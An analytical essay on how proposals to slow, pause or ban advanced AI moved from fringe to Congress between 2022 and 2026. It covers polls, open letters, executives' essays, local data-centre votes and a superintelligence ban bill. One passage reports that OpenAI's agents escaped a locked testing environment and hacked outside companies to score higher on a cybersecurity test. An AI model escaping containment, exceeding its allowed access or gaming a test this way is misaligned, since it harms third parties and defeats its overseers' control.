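Bursztyn and colleagues found that most of the young married men in a study in Saudi Arabia privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers then told some of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the men who were not told.

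This mechanism can make public only opinions that people already hold. If a shared premise has shaped what people privately think, as Chomsky believes, showing them the results of a secret ballot will not bring out any dissent.

### Radical allies and divided elites

A more extreme group can also make a moderate one look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people for *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group and another group in the same movement. They supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, apparently because the moderates then seemed less radical. A radical agenda alone had no similar effect, so merely proposing a ban may do little to make a milder rule look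 sensible.

Some evidence comes from real protests. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's main ring road for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, had risen from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The change was small, and the study had no comparison group that missed the protests.

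Splits among powerful people can bring an excluded question into public debate quickly. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that whoever is losing a private fight has a reason to involve the public. If that person is a senator or the head of a large company, reporters already consider them worth quoting. But insiders who raise a question also get to word it, and they have little reason to word it in a way that threatens their own position.

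### From a blog post to a bill

In under four years, the question of whether to slow or stop the development of more powerful AI went from one that even worried researchers avoided to the subject of a bill in Congress. The idea dates back to at least April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Wired* magazine that people give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology.

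In December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the researcher Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay addressed largely to people who feared that AI might destroy humanity. Many of them hoped to build a safe system before anyone built a dangerous one. Grace (2022) wrote that trying to stop people from building the dangerous system at all was a "basic and obvious thing worthy of at least consideration". She thought her colleagues had neglected it because it seemed extreme, hopeless or unfriendly to the people building AI. She replied that societies had often slowed technologies down, including nuclear power and human cloning.

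These people had left a slowdown off their own agenda, partly because they expected to lose. No editor or official had kept them from discussing it.

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the pause letter (dated 22 March 2023). The signers asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but said this did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading company paused.

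The letter got wide coverage, but that did not make its more radical supporters respectable. On 29 March, *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner on AI risk, who thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted to shut down the development of powerful AI indefinitely. At a White House briefing the next day, a Fox News reporter read out his warning that everyone on Earth would die, and other reporters laughed. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement on the risk of extinction, which did not propose slowing AI development.

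On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that went further than its pause letter. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed.

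Those executives began to talk about slowing down in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman found the breach "viscerally" alarming and later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

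A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The website lists 1,171 signers, and Nolan (2026) gives a slightly higher number in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers, who included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. These tools would make it possible to slow down without committing anyone to do it.

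In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave one reason for signing: the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This recalls Kuran's ten protesters, because an employee who privately wanted to slow down could now see that more than a thousand others would say something close to that in public.

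On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for an outright ban on superintelligence (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). Amodei's first essay on the subject came nine days later (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman and Musk responded favourably.

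Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

President Trump, who opposed a slowdown because he thought it would help China, announced an agreement with the companies on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November Amodei published a second essay outlining legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model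 could help build the next one.

### What could people tell the pollsters?

Pollsters raised the question of whether to build very capable AI long before Congress did, and years before it became a prominent political issue. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person. Thirty-one percent supported it and 27 percent opposed it.

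Polls about slowing AI development became common after the pause letter. In early April 2023, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". 69 percent supported it and 13 percent opposed it. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities used wording it considered somewhat more neutral and found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against. The different wording may account for much of the 18-point gap in support, but supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one even in the second poll.

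Later polls offered people different sets of answers. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked about the speed of AI development in July 2023, and Gallup asked about the trade-off between speed and safety rules in the spring of 2025. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll to accompany its 2025 statement. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in late September 2026.

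| Poll | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Several, including waiting until superhuman AI is proven safe, and never building it | 64% wait or never, 5% fast development without regulation |
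| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four, including stopping and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

The AP-NORC question presupposes that AI development will continue. All three answers describe its speed, so someone who wants the development of powerful AI to stop has to answer "too fast", as does someone who would like new models every six months instead of every three. Quinnipiac let people choose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 30 percent did. Many of the 64 percent who answered "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll probably wanted more than a slowdown, but that poll could not show it.

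Even Quinnipiac's wording leaves out a permanent halt, because "until" suggests that development would resume. The Future of Life Institute did offer "never" as an answer, but its headline figure combines the people who chose it with those who would accept superhuman AI once it was proved safe. These two groups want different policies if nobody can prove it safe.

Adding a more extreme answer to a poll question can also raise support for the middle option. People often pick a compromise between extremes, so offering "stop" may make "slow down" more attractive. Perhaps this is part of why CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A pollster could test this by offering a random half of the sample an extra answer, "never build AI more capable than people", and checking whether support for slowing down rises or falls.

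Asking directly whether companies should build superintelligent AI avoids the presupposition about pace. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll in which more than half of American voters opposed building it. That is about twice the opposition Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018, but the two polls described different systems, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

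### A vote on building, town by town

Some Americans have voted on whether to build data centres, the warehouses full of computers on which AI runs, though not on whether to build AI itself. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, a November 2026 report by the news site Political Wire, cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

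These votes resemble the committee in which any member may propose an amendment. Residents of a town usually cannot get Congress to vote on AI, but in many places they can collect signatures to put a local measure on the ballot. Neither an AI company nor a party leader has to approve the question. Voters could then refuse or restrict construction, instead of advising on how to do it safely.

Opponents cited electricity and water bills and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, published that month by the news organisation Capital B. The results therefore do not show that these towns wanted to slow AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still object to a noisy data centre nearby. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the towns are not a fair sample of the country. A company turned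 away from one town can look for land in another.

Still, the local fights gave politicians an issue that voters cared about enough to act on. Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a national moratorium on building data centres. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that by July 2026 the push for one was "going mainstream" among House Democrats. Politicians who already opposed data centres over electricity bills could more easily come to oppose what the centres were built for.

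### Did the public or the powerful move first?

Indexing predicts that the question of slowing AI would become respectable when executives and legislators took it up. The Mackinac Center's account predicts that public opinion would change first. Timing alone favors the Mackinac Center's account, since majorities of the public wanted a pause or a slowdown in 2023, three years before the heads of the leading companies asked for one.

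The public also does not seem to have been copying its leaders' views in 2026. Trump opposed a slowdown, but AP-NORC found that 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. The executives are unlikely to have persuaded many people by personal authority, since only 24 percent of Americans said in a Quinnipiac University Poll that they had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

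But public opinion cannot explain why slowing AI became a respectable question when it did. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was still 50 percent in June 2025. If majority opinion were enough, politicians should have taken up a slowdown in 2023. They may have held back because few voters cared much about AI. The Mackinac Center's version of the Overton window does not account for how strongly voters feel, although a politician has more to fear from 10 percent of voters who will decide their vote on an issue than from 70 percent who will have forgotten it by election day.

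Elites also played a part in shaping the public's views in 2023. The pause letter gave people a specific proposal, and news about it may have contributed to the rise in concern. Its signers were famous scientists and businessmen but mostly held no office, so the heavy coverage does not fit a strict version of indexing. The laughter in the White House briefing room fits better, because Bennett expected outsiders without official allies to be portrayed negatively.

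Indexing fits the events of summer 2026 better. Within about two months, the head of OpenAI, more than a thousand employees, two members of Congress and the head of Anthropic all proposed some form of slowdown, and national news agencies reported it as a serious dispute. The Associated Press presented Trump as at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk. The propaganda model also allows for open coverage when powerful people are split in this way.

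A simpler explanation for some of this is that AI changed. A question can enter public debate because the evidence for asking it has become much stronger. Amodei said he wrote his essay because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack. Reporters and legislators could see the attacks for themselves.

Amodei's own account supports both explanations. Earlier in 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had backed milder policies because they "felt like all that was possible", a judgment about what others would accept. By September he was saying that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, which is an objection to the pause itself. He may have believed both, but only the first reason would mean that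 the limits of debate had constrained him.

Counting news stories could help separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have published a count that tracks proposals to slow, pause or ban AI from 2022 to 2026. Piper and Pearman's collection of articles ends in September 2024, and their analysis measures tone. A useful count would record how many stories mentioned each proposal each week, whom they quoted and whether they treated the proposal as practical. If coverage of a slowdown jumped after the hacking disclosure of 21 July, before executives and legislators had endorsed one, events would explain more of the coverage. If it jumped only after Sanders and Amodei spoke in September, and fell whenever they stopped talking about a slowdown, indexing would explain more of it.

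### Does arguing about pace take building for granted?

The argument between Trump and Amodei looks much like the one between hawks and doves. Trump wanted to press ahead so that China would not gain an advantage, while Amodei wanted to go more slowly without giving up the American lead. Both assumed that American companies should build more powerful AI and that the United States should stay in front, so their argument about speed left out the view that nobody should build superintelligence. Amodei wrote that "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and the employees began their statement by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future.

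Critics outside this argument noticed the premises its sides shared. China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why the industry should be allowed to set its own speed, and denied that anything about AI's future is inevitable.

Amodei (2026) states his premise openly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI" but how, and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Because he argues for the premise, readers who disagree know which claims to dispute.

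People who wanted fewer rules also criticized Amodei's proposals. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported that December in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry has turned the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. The charge is plausible because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Karpf, who has little else in common with Sacks, also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

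The details of the plan give some support to each side. Requiring companies to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one would restrict the leading companies first, and Anthropic was one of them. But if every leading company has to wait, their ranking may not change. A rule can also both help Anthropic and protect the public, so showing that a company would profit does not show that the rule is bad. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan at first met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

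The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the best evidence that building superintelligence is no longer taken for granted. Members of Congress sponsored it, and the Associated Press reported on it at length without ridicule. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quoted Sanders asking whether "we really want to develop a super intelligence" that could escape human control. Cappelletti also quoted an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who supported the bill, and correctly noted that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress.

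The bill's sponsors and critics are arguing publicly about whether to build some kinds of AI. The sponsors do not propose to ban all AI, and how much their bill would stop depends on how it defines the banned systems. Cappelletti describes them as systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Sanders and Casar's summary is stricter because it covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Critics argue that this would outlaw some AI that people already use.

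Reporters sometimes conflate the proposals. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) opened by saying that the bill came amid "industry and government calls for a pause" on the most advanced development. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had said explicitly that he was not asking for a pause.
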